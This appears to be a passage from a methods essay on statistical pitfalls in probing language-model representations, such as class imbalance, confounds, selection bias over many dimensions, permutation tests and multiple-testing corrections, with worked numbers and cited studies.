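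Klubička and colleagues trained and tested each probe 50 times and calculated a confidence interval for the average score. BERT's interval was ±0.0002, but on a fixed test set the runs differ only in the probe's starting point and other random parts of training. The interval therefore doesn't measure how much the score would change with different sentences. With 268 idiomatic and 123 literal examples, the standard error from the choice of sentences is about 0.02, 100 times the quoted 0.0002. The researchers also repeated the experiment with different sets of test phrases, which is a better check on small differences, such as the rise in score after they deleted half of each vector.

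The balance also varies greatly between phrases. Only 5 of the 61 examples of "see stars" are idiomatic, compared with 48 of the 53 examples of "find your feet". A classifier that always gave the more common label for each phrase, ignoring the rest of the sentence, would be right 77 per cent of the time.

"See stars" provides 56 of the 123 literal test sentences. A dimension that only recognised this phrase would be 82 per cent accurate on the test set, with an AUC of 0.72. Training a probe on other phrases would not particularly favour such a dimension, but a researcher who searched for the best dimension on the test set could easily pick it. AUC corrects for the overall ratio of idiomatic to literal sentences, but not for differences in that ratio between phrases.

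The dataset is also about a hundredth the size of the standard probing datasets, and it covers only verb–noun expressions, most of them fairly common. Klubička and colleagues recommend correcting its errors and adding examples to balance the labels.

### Changing the class ratio

Uneven labels can also change which representation seems best. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, compared seven methods of turning a sentence into a vector. For four binary tasks, they changed the class ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 and 1:10 and trained logistic regressions on 10,000 to 30,000 sentences. They then correlated the methods' scores on the uneven data with their scores on the balanced data.

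The correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8 for swapped words and subject–verb agreement, but typically zero for subject number and voice. For those two properties, the balanced results were therefore little help in predicting which method would do best on uneven data. Results at 1:10 matched the balanced results slightly less closely than those at 1:5.

The zeros may exaggerate the disagreement. In their main analysis, Eger and colleagues recorded a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which with seven methods means any correlation below about 0.55. If they used the same rule here, some of the zeros could be moderate correlations. Even so, a researcher who ranks BERT's dimensions on uneven data should check whether the ranking holds at other ratios. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) ran this kind of check on probes that use SAE latents, varying the share of positive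 training examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding these probes to a set of standard methods did not improve results on average.

Balancing the training data by discarding examples of the common class can make a probe worse. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared balanced training with training on many more negative examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the uneven data raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on a second dataset. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.007 or less. Keeping the extra examples and using a score that allows for the imbalance therefore makes sense when the rarer class is very small.

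### When the rarer class has longer sentences

Researchers who need more examples of a rare class may take them from a different source, where sentences can be longer or shorter. Suppose the 800 plain sentences come from conversations and average 10 words, while the 200 negated ones come from news reports and average 16, both with a standard deviation of 3. A dimension that tracks only length then classifies 89 per cent of the sentences correctly, nine points above the majority baseline, with an AUC of 0.92.

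Discarding 600 plain sentences at random would balance the labels but leave the AUC at 0.92, because the remaining plain sentences would still be shorter than the negated ones. Matching the classes on length would remove this difference, but only about 18 plain sentences have 16 or more words, compared with about 100 negated ones. The researcher could therefore keep at most about 110 sentences from each class. With so few examples, a useless dimension is more likely to do well by luck.

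### The best of 768 useless dimensions

Suppose none of BERT's 768 dimensions contains any information about tense. A researcher tests a fixed cut-off on each one, using 50 past-tense and 50 present-tense sentences. Each cut-off's answers are then like 100 tosses of a fair coin, so the number of correct answers averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

The probability that a particular dimension gets at least 66 right is only about 0.0009. But the researcher tests 768 dimensions, and if they are independent, the probability that none of them gets that many right is

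(1 − 0.0009)⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50

The best dimension therefore has an even chance of scoring 66 per cent or more. Its expected score is 65.7 per cent, even though every dimension is useless.

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for other sample sizes. The highest of 768 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.17 standard deviations above the mean, so with *n* balanced examples

expected best accuracy ≈ 50% + 3.17 × 50%/√n

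The next table also includes a search through 131,000 numbers, about as many as LASSO searched in Llama 3.1 8B for signs of grammaticality. The multiplier for that search is about 4.4.

| Balanced examples | Expected best of 768 | Expected best of 131,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 72% |
| 400 | 58% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 52% |

Using more examples lowers the best score expected by luck much more than searching fewer dimensions does. Many dimensions in a real model are correlated, so the search amounts to fewer than 768 independent attempts, which usually lowers the best score slightly. Choosing each dimension's cut-off on the same 100 sentences raises the best score. If the researcher can also decide whether high values mean past or present, the expected best score rises to about 69 per cent.

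Uneven labels also make lucky results more likely. With 80 sentences in one class and 20 in the other, the expected best balanced accuracy is about 70 per cent, because accuracy on the smaller class depends on only 20 sentences. The expected best AUC rises from 0.68 with equal classes to 0.73.

### Choosing and scoring on different data

The simplest remedy is to choose the dimension on one set of sentences and score it on another. A useless dimension that got 66 per cent in the search will average 50 per cent on new sentences. Torroba Hennigen et al. and Stańczak et al. both kept a separate test set for this reason.

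Cross-validation gives the same protection only if the researcher repeats the search within each fold. If they choose the dimension using all 100 sentences and then cross-validate a probe on it, the lucky pattern is already present in every fold and the score stays near 66 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by selecting the features again in each training fold when it tunes probes that use 1, 20 or 100 features. The study also removes test texts that appear in the training data, since duplicates would let a lucky pattern carry over to the test set.

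### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* measures how well the whole search does when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels, searches all 768 dimensions again, records the best score and repeats this many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

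B is the number of shuffles. With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

Shuffled runs give a fair baseline only if each one repeats the search for the best dimension. Suppose the best of the 768 dimensions scores 68 per cent on the 100 sentences. If the researcher shuffles the labels but tests only that dimension, a score this high will occur about once in 5,000 shuffles. If they repeat the full search each time, it will occur about once in seven. Skipping the search therefore makes a score that luck could easily produce look like overwhelming evidence.

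Shuffling keeps the class ratio the same, so this test also accounts for uneven labels. But it doesn't rule out confounds, so a dimension that only recognises "see stars" could still pass on the idiom dataset. Shuffling labels only among sentences with the same phrase would keep "see stars" usually literal, and would test whether a dimension distinguishes idiomatic from literal uses of one phrase.

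Another control replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some principal components across the layers of a BERT model with random weights had "significant" correlations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond.

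The study also trained probes on pretrained BERT and on 100 versions with random weights. This comparison tests whether BERT's training improved a probe's score, whereas shuffling the labels tests whether the score could be luck. Probes on every layer of pretrained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the input vectors and survives random processing.

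### Correcting for many tests

With 100 balanced sentences, a dimension must classify at least 59 correctly for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. If all 768 dimensions are useless, about 34 will still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 70 and leaves at most a 5 per cent chance that any useless dimension passes. But a dimension with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would then pass only about one time in six.

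*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tests 24,576 SAE features in GPT-2 with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than plain Bonferroni. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The study uses this correction instead of a method that permits a certain share of false findings, because the next step is to interpret each selected feature by hand.

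For a first search, permitting some false findings can be more practical. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, examined the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE latents in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no extra information about sentiment. An L1-penalised regression then receives both versions, and each latent gets the score

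W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless latent is as likely to score negatively as positively, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the cutoff so that at most 10 per cent of the selected latents should be false findings on average, and 129 latents passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent represent noise or spurious correlations, which seems too strong. L1 regression often drops one of two nearly identical latents, and a latent with a weak but real signal can fail the test. The test's guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents' true distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated as Gaussian. A latent that tracks a surface feature linked to sentiment could pass, because its correlation with the labels is real.

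### Repeating the search

A search on new sentences is unlikely to select the same useless dimension again. If all 768 dimensions are equally useless, the probability that two independent searches choose the same one is 1 in 768. Repeating the search on new data is therefore a much stronger check than retraining the probe on the same data with a different random seed, which can reproduce the same lucky pattern every time.

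*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected dimensions to distinguish AI-written from human text, repeating the selection 15 times for each of six text generators. It chose from 9,216 dimensions, 768 in each of BERT's 12 layers. On average, two selections for the same generator shared 67 to 76 per cent of the dimensions that appeared in either one, compared with less than 1 per cent for random sets. Probes using only the 45 to 62 most stable dimensions were 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accurate.

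Chance alone is very unlikely to produce this much overlap, but the comparison with chance probably makes it look more surprising than it is. Folds of one dataset share many training texts, so even a lucky dimension would tend to reappear. A stable dimension could also track a confound, such as a length difference between the AI-written and human texts, which would be present in every fold.
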